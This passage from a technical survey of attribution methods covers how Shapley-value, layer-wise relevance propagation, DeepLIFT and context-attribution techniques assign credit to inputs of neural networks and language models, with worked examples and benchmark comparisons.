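A dash means the method ran out of memory or reached the 600-second limit. Trying every set was faster than VeriSHAP up to 20 features but failed beyond that. VeriSHAP reached exact values for up to 25 features and useful bounds for 60, where there are more than $10^{18}$ sets. It found no tight bounds on three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features, so the number of features does not predict the difficulty well.

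Boetius and colleagues tested VeriSHAP on a small convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits, dividing an image into 64 square patches and using a zero baseline. There are $2^{64}$ sets of patches, but VeriSHAP computed the exact shares in 34 seconds because the score was constant across very many of them. This depended on how the network behaved with that baseline, so the running time for another network could be very different.

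The running time seems to depend less on the size of the network than on the complexity of what it computes. On the mushroom data, it grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, for networks with up to 32,768 hidden units. Most of these networks classified the data perfectly, so they had probably learned similar functions. With eight hidden units, computing exact values took 25 seconds with ReLU, 70 with SiLU (the activation in many language models' gates) and 670 with tanh.

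Sampling is still much faster when a rough answer will do, but the size of its error can't be determined from a single run. On the three largest datasets with exact values, Boetius and colleagues gave KernelSHAP as many samples as the GPU's memory allowed, and it never matched VeriSHAP's accuracy. Exact values can therefore also be used to test the estimators, which was previously possible only on very small problems.

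None of the networks tested was a transformer, and the largest tabular dataset had 60 features, while a prompt often has thousands of tokens. For language models, researchers therefore estimate attributions from a limited number of removals, often of whole sentences, as in ContextCite.

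## Passing the output backward under a conservation rule

Measuring removal effects takes at least one forward pass per input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2015, takes one forward pass and one backward pass, however many inputs there are. The backward pass carries shares of the target score, called relevance, instead of derivatives. It divides the score at the output among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's relevance among the units one layer further down, and continues until it reaches the inputs.

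### The basic rule

Suppose that unit $j$ adds up weighted activations from the layer below, $z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j$, and has received the amount $R_j$. Each unit $i$ gets a fraction of $R_j$ equal to its fraction of the sum:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j.$$

Programs usually add a tiny number $\epsilon$ to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A ReLU has only one input, so it passes its whole amount back to that input.

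In the running example, $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at (2, 1), the output is 2, and all 2 units go to the sum inside the ReLU. That sum is $2 + 1 - 1 = 2$, so the rule assigns 2 to $x_1$, 1 to $x_2$ and −1 to the bias. The three shares add up to the output, but the inputs' shares alone add up to 3. If we leave the bias out of the division, the denominator is $2 + 1 = 3$, and the inputs get 4/3 and 2/3, which add up to 2.

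LRP is built around conservation, the requirement that the amounts have the same total at every layer. A bias that keeps a share technically violates conservation, because that share never reaches the inputs (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024, *AttnLRP*). Bach and colleagues preserved it by counting each bias as an extra unit with an activation of 1. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, suggest setting all biases to zero to check the code, since the input shares must then add up to the target score.

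The basic rule, with the bias keeping its share, is gradient times input in another form. Suppose that unit $j$ has the amount $R_j = z_j\, \partial f / \partial z_j$. Substituting this into the rule cancels $z_j$ and leaves

$$R_i = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = a_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i},$$

so if the two methods agree at one layer, they agree at the layer below. A ReLU preserves the agreement because its output equals its input times its slope.

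With other activation functions, gradient times input no longer matches LRP. At $z = 1$, SiLU returns 0.73, but its input times its slope is 0.93. LRP passes back the amount it received, while gradient times input increases it by 27%. Arras and colleagues prove that the two methods match for SiLU if the ratio $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)/z$ is held constant when taking the gradient. They give similar proofs for the other common LRP rules, so ordinary gradient software can compute LRP if a few quantities are held constant. For AttnLRP, a variant for transformers, this approach was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original program.

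### What conservation leaves undecided

If each layer passes on exactly what it received, the shares at the input must add up to the target score. *HiLRP* (2026), which adapts LRP to vision transformers, presents this constraint as what separates a relevance map from a heuristic, but a rule that sent everything to the first input would also satisfy it. Achtibat and colleagues accept that many divisions conserve the total, and they also require a good rule to approximate the original function's behaviour.

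Researchers have proposed many such rules, often because the basic rule gives noisy maps for image networks. The $\alpha\beta$-rule divides positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\, \frac{[a_i w_{ij}]^+}{\sum_k [a_k w_{kj}]^+} - \beta\, \frac{[a_i w_{ij}]^-}{\sum_k [a_k w_{kj}]^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1,$$

where $[u]^+$ is the size of $u$ if it is positive, $[u]^-$ is its size if it is negative, and each is 0 otherwise. (The full rule also includes biases in the denominators.) With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ it becomes the $z^+$-rule, which ignores negative contributions. The $\gamma$-rule is a compromise that multiplies positive weights by $1 + \gamma$ before applying the basic rule. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at (2, 1), where the output is 1, the rules give:

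| Rule | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| $\gamma$-rule with $\gamma = 1$ | 4/3 | −1/3 | 1 |
| $z^+$-rule | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| In proportion to absolute size | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The shares in every row sum to the output, but the share of $x_2$ ranges from −1 to 1/3. Setting $x_2$ to zero would raise the output from 1 to 2, so a positive share is hard to defend as a description of this function.

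*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) gives these choices a common mathematical form by describing the backward pass as a game in which two players choose a path from the output towards the inputs. It proves that the $\alpha\beta$-rules correspond to equilibria of that game in ReLU networks. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine the weights given to paths with positive and negative contributions. The result clarifies what each rule computes, but does not identify one as correct.

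### Differences from a reference

DeepLIFT, which Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues published in 2017, divides the change in the output from a reference input instead of the output itself. The program runs the network on both inputs and records how much each unit's value changes. At a linear layer the biases cancel, because they are the same in both runs, so unit $i$ is responsible for $w_{ij}\,\Delta a_i$ of the change $\Delta z_j$. At an activation function, the common "rescale" rule uses the ratio of the two changes as a multiplier:

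$$m = \frac{\Delta a}{\Delta z}.$$

In the running example, with (0, 0) as the reference, the ReLU's input goes from −1 to 2 and the output from 0 to 2. The multiplier is therefore 2/3, and the shares are $2 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{4}{3}$ and $1 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{2}{3}$. DeepLIFT also handles the saturated function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$, the ReLU's input falls by 2 and its output by 1, so the multiplier is 1/2 and $x$ gets the function's whole rise of 1. Basic LRP assigns all of that 1 to the outer bias, because the ReLU's output at $x = 2$ is 0.

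In the running example, DeepLIFT gives the same shares as integrated gradients (IG). The ratio $\Delta a / \Delta z$ is the average slope of the activation function between the two values of $z$. IG also averages slopes, and the two averages are equal if $z$ changes at a constant rate along the straight line, as it does for every unit in the first layer. Deeper in the network, $z$ can speed up, slow down or reverse. DeepLIFT uses only the values at the two ends of the line, so it needs a single backward pass but may give different shares.

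*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) writes DeepLIFT's shares as a fixed matrix times the difference $x - x'$, as long as no unit changes its activation regime. This holds if the reference is in the same regime as the input. In the running example, the unit is off at the reference and on at both (2, 1) and (4, 2), but the multiplier rises from 2/3 at the first point to 5/6 at the second.

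### Two networks for the same function

LRP and DeepLIFT both depend on the values of internal units, so rewriting a network can change the shares. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with two networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

When $x_1$ is at least 1, both subtract 1 from it and the formulas agree. When $x_1$ is below 1, both return 0. At (3, 1) the output is 1, and with a reference of (0, 0) the shares are:

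| Method | Shares in $f$ | Shares in $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP, bias left out | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| LRP, bias keeps a share | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

In $g$, the input to the outer ReLU is 0 at the reference and 1 at (3, 1), so DeepLIFT's multiplier for that unit is 1. Along the straight line between the two points, however, the unit's input is negative for the first half, so the unit is off there. IG's attributions reflect this because IG integrates the gradient along that line.

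The last row is the same for both networks because it is gradient times input, which depends only on the function. But its input shares add up to 2 instead of 1. Leaving out the bias corrects the sum but breaks implementation invariance.

The $z^+$-rule can fail much more severely. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) uses grids of images in which each classifier output receives information from only one cell. Inserting a linear layer that left the function unchanged moved nearly all of the $z^+$-rule's credit to cells that could not affect the output.

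A toy network shows how this is possible. It computes $y = x_1$ as $(x_1 + 100x_2) - 100x_2$. When both inputs are 1, the $z^+$-rule passes credit only through the bracketed term, where $x_2$ supplies 100 of the 101 units. So $x_2$ gets about 99% of the credit, even though it doesn't affect the output. The basic rule also passes credit through the subtracted term, and correctly gives $x_2$ a share of 100 − 100 = 0.

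### Why transformers break conservation

The basic rule assumes that units add up contributions with fixed weights. In a transformer, normalisation and attention do something else. Ali and colleagues analysed gradient times input as a form of LRP, which allowed them to check conservation one component at a time. As described earlier, normalisation destroys almost the whole total, and an attention head usually changes it. The surplus that appears when relevance passes from the head's outputs $y_j$ back to the input tokens $x$ is

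$$2 \sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(s_j, x)^\top\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}.$$

Here $s_j$ contains the scores from comparing query $j$ with each key, and the covariance treats the attention weights as probabilities. (This simple form assumes that the scores and the inputs both average zero under those weights.)

Attention contains two products, query times key and attention weight times value, and a rule that passes the full amount to both factors of a product doubles the total. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) addresses this problem and a related one in skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If the two terms are 100 and −99, they add up to 1, and the basic rule multiplies the incoming amount by 100 for one and by −99 for the other. The total is still right, but the individual amounts become very large. The paper rescales the amounts after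 each such operation so that the total stays the same and the parts stay bounded. Arras and colleagues consider conservation artificial when it is obtained by rescaling, and they left the method out of their comparison.

Even a rule that handles every layer can lose part of the total at the input. *Revisiting LRP* (NeurIPS 2025) points out that existing LRP methods for transformers ignored positional encodings, which represent each token's position in the text, and so lost the relevance that belongs to position.

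### Freezing attention or sharing the credit

There are two main repairs for attention. Ali and colleagues freeze the attention weights, which conserves the total but assigns no relevance to the queries and keys. Achtibat and colleagues object that this leaves out part of the computation, so their method, AttnLRP, also sends relevance through the attention weights to the queries and keys. Both methods freeze the divisor in normalisation.

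AttnLRP divides products with the half rule, which gives each factor half of the incoming amount. For the product $x_1 x_2$ at (3, 2), the 6 units become 3 and 3. When attention weights multiply value vectors, half of the relevance goes to the values and half to the weights. Relevance at the weights $a_i$ then has to pass through the softmax, the function that turns comparison scores $s_i$ into weights. Achtibat and colleagues use

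$$R_{s_i} = s_i \Big(R_{a_i} - a_i \sum_k R_{a_k}\Big),$$

which is gradient times input for the softmax alone. Another application of the half rule divides the result between query and key.

The softmax step does not conserve the total. Arras and colleagues justify this by comparing the softmax to a layer with a bias, because the softmax returns equal positive weights even when every score is zero. No input receives the share that comes from this default behaviour.

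That share can be large, as in the attention head from the earlier examples, where $v_1 = 10$, $v_2 = 0$, $q = 5$ and the output is 9.93.

| Method | $v_1$ | $q$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, nothing frozen | 9.93 | 0.33 | 10.27 |
| Attention frozen | 9.93 | 0 | 9.93 |
| AttnLRP | 4.97 | 0.17 | 5.13 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 8.63 | 1.31 | 9.93 |
| Leave-one-out effects | 9.93 | 4.93 | 14.87 |

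AttnLRP assigns half of the output to the attention weight, but only 3% of that half reaches $q$. Although $q$ produced the softmax's near-saturation, it receives little because the rule relies on the softmax's slope, which is close to zero there. The query's share is therefore far smaller than the effect of removing it.

The shares under the half rule also depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the example $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the network computes $(x_1 x_2)x_3$, the shares are (6, 6, 12), and if it computes $x_1(x_2 x_3)$, they are (12, 6, 6). DeepSHAP fails on the same function for the same reason. Removing any one input lowers the output by 24 in both networks.

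### How the rules compare with leave-one-out effects

You et al. then tested how closely LRP follows leave-one-out effects in trained models. They chose leave-one-out effects as the reference because these effects depend only on the function and LRP equals them for a linear function without biases.

Their simplest experiment used attention without a softmax, which a network can compute from its queries, keys and values as either $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$, with identical results. They built both versions with the same weights, trained to recognise small images of handwritten digits. The AttnLRP shares of the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79, while the IG shares agreed perfectly. Neither method's shares tracked the leave-one-out effects. Their correlation with those effects was −0.37 for IG, and 0.07 and −0.07 for the two versions of AttnLRP. Implementation invariance therefore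 did not ensure that IG's shares predicted the effects of removing inputs.

They also tested a real transformer, BERT, a 2018 language model, which was trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They masked one token at a time, recorded the change in the predicted class's logit, and correlated these changes with each method's shares for every review. They also ran a deletion test, which compares the damage from removing the highest-ranked tokens first with the damage from removing the lowest-ranked first. A larger gap means a better ranking.

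| Method | Correlation, short reviews | Correlation, long reviews | Deletion gap, short | Deletion gap, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Attention frozen | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |

(Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and ignores everything else.)

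You et al. blame the half rule and the softmax rule. They argue that the softmax rule passes relevance back even when the weights are uniform by default, and that it relies on the local slope, which reveals little about the effect of removing a token altogether. On short reviews, dropping the softmax rule in only the last six of BERT's twelve layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, while dropping it in only the first five raised the correlation to 0.26. They conclude that the rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers.

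The long reviews support that conclusion less well. Freezing attention everywhere made almost no difference, and freezing it in only the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20. You et al. suggest that longer texts contain more correlated features. The BERT experiments also cannot separate the two rules, because freezing attention removes both the softmax step and the equal split between weights and values.

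A low correlation with leave-one-out effects also does not necessarily indicate an error. On long reviews, both LRP versions produced deletion gaps about twice as large as the leave-one-out ranking did. This may be because removing one token at a time misses words that repeat one another, although the test deleted blocks of 16 tokens, which did not match the single-token effects. The correlation calculation may also be flawed, because You and colleagues divided each set of shares by its sum. A negative sum would reverse the sign of the correlation and could pull the averages towards zero.

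In any case, correlation is a lenient test of whether shares are exact as removal effects, because it ignores their scale.

### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues compared the methods on subject-verb agreement. A language model has to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb when a noun of the other number stands between the subject and the verb. The target score is the difference between the logits of the two forms. A good method should give the subject a large share, since the subject determines the correct form.

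They used about 28,000 sentences from Wikipedia and kept those on which the model was right. Besides the two LRP versions, they tested ALTI-Logit, which splits the logit into contributions from each attention and MLP block and traces only the attention contributions back to tokens. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which at least one of the two highest-ranked tokens belonged to the subject.

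| Model | ALTI-Logit | Attention frozen | AttnLRP | Size of gradient | Gradient times input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | – | 68.8 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 29.2 | 8.0 |
| BERT large | – | 56.0 | 64.1 | 55.5 | 21.2 | 8.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 86.7 | 73.8 | 70.5 | 59.2 | 26.2 | 27.7 |
| GPT-2 XL | 88.5 | 82.3 | 77.9 | 57.9 | 32.1 | 27.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 69.0 | 69.0 | 88.4 | 28.3 | 36.5 | 24.1 |
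| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.4 | 74.7 | 88.5 | 27.5 | 37.7 | 24.1 |

AttnLRP was clearly best on the Llama models, and ALTI-Logit on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference, since the models have similar components. Unmodified gradient times input did no better than chance on GPT-2 small.

On BERT, AttnLRP identified the subject more often than the version with frozen attention, although You and colleagues found that the frozen version better matched the effects of removing inputs. The tests use different criteria. Arras and colleagues check whether the ranking picks out a particular word, which assumes that the model relies on that word. If the model used other clues, an accurate attribution would look wrong.

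The results also depend on details of the benchmark. An earlier version treated the first subject in the sentence as the answer, even if it belonged to a different verb. Correcting this raised ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81, on a scale where 1 means that the subject always ranks first. Another measure counted the subject as correct if its share was positive, and any other token as correct if its share was zero or less. Random shares scored higher on this measure than all three decomposition methods, which suggests that the measure was poor.

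For vision transformers, *Playing the Network Backward* favours holding the attention weights fixed. Passing ordinary gradients through the attention block instead lowered its localisation score from 0.711 to 0.624. *HiLRP* also passes relevance through attention, using a rule designed to conserve it. The best choice may therefore depend on the model and the purpose.

### One rule per operation

Most LRP programs have a rule for each type of layer, so a new architecture requires new code. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) instead defines rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. Its program, DynamicLRP, follows the graph of operations that software such as PyTorch already records to compute gradients.

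That graph does not store every value LRP needs. To divide the relevance of $a + b$ between its terms, LRP needs the values of $a$ and $b$, but PyTorch does not store them for the addition because the gradient is 1 for both terms. When a value is missing, DynamicLRP creates a placeholder called a promise and continues down the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute $a$ and $b$. It then completes the division.

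The rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including image, speech and language models and Mamba, which is not a transformer. On a vision transformer, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 in a test that blurs the most and least relevant patches, while IG scored 0.10. DynamicLRP ran about 60% faster than AttnLRP but used more memory. On VGG16, an older image classifier, it scored 1.77, compared with 1.69 for an existing LRP program.

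These results show that the program is general and competitive, but high coverage means only that nearly every operation has a rule. Lee and Millan Arias propose dividing relevance at an addition in proportion to each term's absolute size. This keeps relevance from exploding in skip connections, but it also gives positive credit to terms that lowered the result, such as $x_2$ in $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The match with AttnLRP doesn't support the softmax rule either, because the vision test skipped the softmax. Because the rules apply to individual operations, two programs that compute the same function in different steps can still get different shares.

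Researchers also use LRP for purposes that do not require exact shares. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, use it in the backward passes of a tool that reads out the concepts a language model represents at its intermediate layers. Relevance patching uses LRP rules to score internal units.

Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, use AttnLRP to change what a model writes. They found that when models answered questions about images, most of the relevance often went to the text, especially when the answer was wrong. At each step of the answer, their method adjusts the attention keys and values to increase the relevance of the image, while limiting the change in the next-word probabilities. On yes-or-no questions about which objects a picture contains, this raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from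 79.8% to 87.9%. In the model's image descriptions, the proportion of sentences mentioning an absent object fell from 52% to 42.7%, though the descriptions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects present.

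## Choosing the output and the inputs when a model writes text

Unlike a classifier, which returns its scores in one step, a language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. The question "which input caused this answer?" is therefore ambiguous. The answer could mean one word, a sentence or the whole response, and the inputs could include or exclude the model's own earlier words.

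Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". When the model predicts "noir", its input includes both the English sentence and the French words it has already produced. "Le chien est" helps predict the next word, so an attribution over the whole input may give those words most of the credit. Someone who wants to know where the meaning of "noir" came from would expect the credit to go to "black". Integrated gradients (IG) can give either result, depending on which tokens can receive credit.

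### Five choices behind an attribution

Nguyen proposes that every attribution for a generative model should state five choices, which together form an "attribution contract". Their initials spell SCOPE:

| Choice | What it specifies | In the translation example |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The number to explain | The logit of "noir", its probability, or the logarithm of that probability |
| Conditioning | What stays at its actual value throughout | "Le chien est", or nothing |
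| Output | The text to explain | "noir", or the whole French sentence |
| Process | How the model generates text | Left to right, one token at a time |
| Eligible features | The inputs that can receive credit | The prompt alone, or the prompt and the earlier French words |

The second and fifth choices determine what the shares add up to. Let $p$ be the prompt and $y$ the words already written, with $p'$ and $y'$ as their baselines. If everything is eligible, a complete method divides up $f(p, y) - f(p', y')$. If the earlier words stay fixed and only the prompt is eligible, then

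$$\sum_{i \in \text{prompt}} \phi_i = f(p, y) - f(p', y),$$

which is what the prompt adds when the earlier words are already there.

Nguyen measured how much these choices matter on OLMoE, the mixture-of-experts model from the completeness test, using 120 factual questions and answers of up to 16 tokens. When every token could receive attribution, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the total absolute attribution, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and the chat template (the markers that separate the turns of a conversation) 36%. Much of the template's share went to the first token of the text, which has no content but attracts attention in many models.

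A similar map for an invented fact in a summary may put most of the credit on the summary's own preceding words. This shows only that those words helped to predict the next one. They may themselves have come from the source document, and the map was not set up to identify which passage led to the false statement. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of concluding from such a map that the document did not matter and that the model's own text caused the error. The mistake matters in practice because that conclusion suggests changing how the model generates text, whereas an error that began with the document calls for examining a passage in it.

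Deleting the model's own words from the finished map does not solve the problem. When Nguyen recomputed the attributions with those words fixed, the new ranking of the prompt tokens had a correlation of only 0.63 with the old one, where 1 would mean the same order. On average, the two rankings shared just over half of their top five tokens. They differ because IG now measures each prompt token's effect with the model's earlier words fully present along the whole path, instead of fading in with the prompt.

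The choice of score changed the rankings by a similar amount. The correlation was 0.57 between the logit and the log-probability, 0.62 between the logit and the probability, and 0.47 between the log-probability and the probability. This may seem odd, since a token's probability and its logarithm always rise and fall together. But if $z_k$ is the logit of token $k$ and $p_k$ its probability, the gradients for the chosen token $t$ are

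$$\nabla \log p_t = \nabla z_t - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k, \qquad \nabla p_t = p_t\, \nabla \log p_t.$$

An input that raises every logit equally gets credit if the chosen output is the logit, but none if it is the log-probability. At any single point, the gradient of the probability is $p_t$ times the gradient of the log-probability, so gradient times input ranks the input tokens identically for both. But IG adds up gradients along a path, and the factor $p_t$ gives more weight to the points where the output token is already likely.

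All these figures come from one method, mainly on one model, with short answers. OLMoE's expert routing also leaves IG with a large completeness residual, so numerical error may explain some of the disagreement between rankings.

### Why this word and not another

Predicting a word involves several decisions at once, such as its part of speech, its number and its topic. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, point out that an ordinary attribution mixes the evidence for all of them. After "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking", and gradient times input typically gives the most credit to the last word, "from". That word explains why a verb ending in "-ing" comes next, but not why GPT-2 predicts "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking".

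Their solution is to explain the difference between the score of the predicted word $w$ and that of an alternative $r$, called the foil. With "crying" as the foil, the word "dog" gets credit for "barking". With "walking" as the foil, "stop" does. For any method that satisfies linearity, the new shares are just differences between the old ones,

$$\phi_i(z_w - z_r) = \phi_i(z_w) - \phi_i(z_r),$$

which is also how *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) defines the contrastive form of ALTI-Logit. A contrast also removes the choice between logits and log-probabilities, since $\log p_w - \log p_r = z_w - z_r$. The investigator has to choose a foil instead.

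Yin and Neubig tested contrastive attribution on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the ungrammatical version with "herself". Grammar determines which earlier word should count as evidence, which is "teenagers" in this example. On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive attributions generally matched this evidence better than ordinary ones, which did not always beat random scores. The advantage tended to be larger when the evidence was farther from the predicted word.

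The benefit to human readers was small. Ten graduate students guessed which of two words GPT-2 had predicted, over 4,000 trials. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. With attributions based on erasing words, they were right 63.1% of the time, and 64.6% with the contrastive version.

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AttnLRP to apply contrasts to real mistakes by small Qwen3 models. They looked for the first wrong token in each failed answer and for an alternative that would have put the model back on a correct course. They required the wrong token's logit to exceed the alternative's by more than 1, which makes the wrong token at least 2.7 times as likely. Only 17% of failures on an agent benchmark met these conditions, compared with about 20% on instruction-following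 and coding benchmarks and 41% on mathematics problems.

In one of these cases, the prompt asked for a travel itinerary without commas and the smallest model wrote a comma anyway. The target was the logit of the comma minus that of " and", so the word "commas" in the instruction should have had a negative share. It did in a larger Qwen3 model, but not in the one that made the mistake. Outside mathematics, Tan and colleagues judged that a map of the input tokens was enough to explain most of the cases that met their conditions. The cases explained this way are at most about a fifth of all failures on those benchmarks. Many mathematical errors remained unexplained. For example, when a model continues "$(1.0175)^{20} \approx 1.4$" with a 0 instead of a 1, the mistake is in the arithmetic, and no word in the prompt accounts for it.

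### Credit for a whole answer

A single token is often too small a target. The usual score for a whole response is its log-probability, which is a sum over its tokens:

$$\log p(y_1, \dots, y_T \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

An investigator can remove part of the prompt and recompute this score for the original response. Letting the model write a new response would measure something different, as Nguyen notes.

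*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of score to find the sentences of a document that led to a response. It distinguishes sentences that caused a statement from sentences that support it. If a model misreads a sentence, that sentence caused the resulting error but does not support it, so a conventional citation would miss the sentence.

The method deletes random sets of sentences and records the probability $P$ of the original response each time. Let $v_i$ be 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it is not. ContextCite then fits the linear model

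$$\log \frac{P}{1 - P} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

and uses the weights $w_i$ as attributions. The fit penalises nonzero weights, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This lets the method work with far fewer runs than there are sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a document of 98 sentences.

Unlike KernelSHAP, ContextCite gives every set the same chance of being drawn and doesn't constrain the sum of the weights. With unlimited samples and no penalty, each sentence's weight would be the average effect of adding it, over all combinations of the others. These weights need not be complete. Suppose three sentences state the same fact and any one of them raises a score from 0 to 1. Adding one of them changes the score only when the other two are absent, which happens in a quarter of the combinations, so each weight is 1/4 and the three add up to 3/4. The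 Shapley values would be 1/3 each, which add up to 1.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on two question-answering datasets and one of news summaries. With 32 runs, it matched or beat attention weights, gradient size, text similarity and leave-one-out effects at finding sentences whose removal made the response less likely. (When only one sentence is removed, no method can beat leave-one-out, by definition.) ContextCite's weights also predicted the effects of new random deletions well. When the researchers hid malicious instructions in a document, ContextCite ranked those instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

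Two related methods replace parts of this procedure. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains one function that uses a model's attention weights to predict the effects of removals, instead of fitting a new linear model for every response. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* keeps a removed token's position in the prompt but lets any token in the vocabulary fill that position. This resembles the conditional version of Shapley values.

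#### Passing credit back through earlier text

ContextCite can also explain one statement within a response by keeping the text before it fixed, but this can hide much of the prompt's influence. If a model has already written "3 × 4 = 12" and then writes "The answer is 12", the prompt has little further effect on the final 12, although it supplied the 3 and the 4. Attributing the log-probability of the whole response avoids this problem, because that log-probability is a sum that includes a term for the first 12, but the result no longer isolates the final statement.

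*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) introduces CAGE, a method that instead passes credit back through the generated text. CAGE first uses an ordinary attribution method to score how much each generated sentence depends on every sentence before it, in the prompt or the response. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1 for each generated sentence. It then passes any credit given to a generated sentence back to the sentences on which that sentence depended, until all the credit reaches the prompt.

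For example, a prompt contains three facts: a box holds 4 pens, Tom has 3 boxes, and he gives away 2 pens. The model writes "Tom has 12 pens" and then "He has 10 left". Suppose the first generated sentence depends equally on the first two facts, and the second depends 80% on the first sentence and 20% on the third fact. Of the three facts, only the third has direct influence on the answer, so a method that counts only direct influence gives the other two no credit. CAGE also splits the first sentence's 80% equally between the first two facts, so the three facts get 40%, 40% and 20%.

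If $A$ is the matrix of these direct weights, the total influence is

$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1},$$

where each further power adds routes with one more step through the text. The sum is finite because a sentence can depend only on earlier ones.

Walker and Ewetz combined CAGE with five attribution methods on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. On arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, they counted a necessary sentence as covered if its share was within 50% of an equal split among the necessary sentences. CAGE improved coverage in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average. The largest gain was from 0.196 to 0.458. The three losses were small, and all occurred with gradient-based methods on the 8-billion-parameter models. CAGE also did better than direct attribution in every deletion test. The coverage measure may favour CAGE somewhat, since passing credit backward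 can even out the shares.

CAGE rescales the shares for each explained sentence so that they add up to 1, so the total is no evidence that they are right. Each share is a fraction of influence, not an amount of the target score, and a sentence that made the answer less likely gets zero. Walker and Ewetz found that keeping negative scores made the results worse. They describe the graph as an abstraction for tracing influence through text, not as a reading of what happens inside the model.

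### Models that do not write from left to right

A diffusion language model fills in its whole answer over several rounds, so it has no next token to explain. Nguyen separates three questions about a model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris": which words of the prompt explain the final answer, which round committed the model to "Paris", and what shaped one of the partly filled answers along the way. To test the question about rounds, the investigator has to alter or skip a round and run the rest of the process to the end, because deleting words cannot test it.

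*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) applies IG at a chosen layer and round. The score is based on the log-probability of the answer tokens. The baseline is the layer's activations when the prompt is masked and the partly written answer stays in place. If the integral is exact, the shares add up to the effect of inserting the prompt at that round. Contrasts between two answers work as before, because IG is linear.

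Researchers used the method to test simple hypotheses about DiffuGPT-M, a small model adapted from GPT-2. After training on a task that asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, the model answered "yes" too often. The attributions for its "yes" and "no" answers both centred just above layer 7 of 24, which did not support the hypothesis that the bias arose because the two answers drew on different layers. On logic puzzles that require a chain of facts, the model's correct answers drew more support from the facts in the chain than expected by chance, especially in the later layers.

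These shares belong to positions in a layer, which don't correspond exactly to input words. After the first layers, the vector at the position of "France" also contains information from other words. By then, some of the prompt's effect has moved to the positions of the answer, so the shares at the prompt's positions alone may not add up to the total.

### Shares and sufficient subsets

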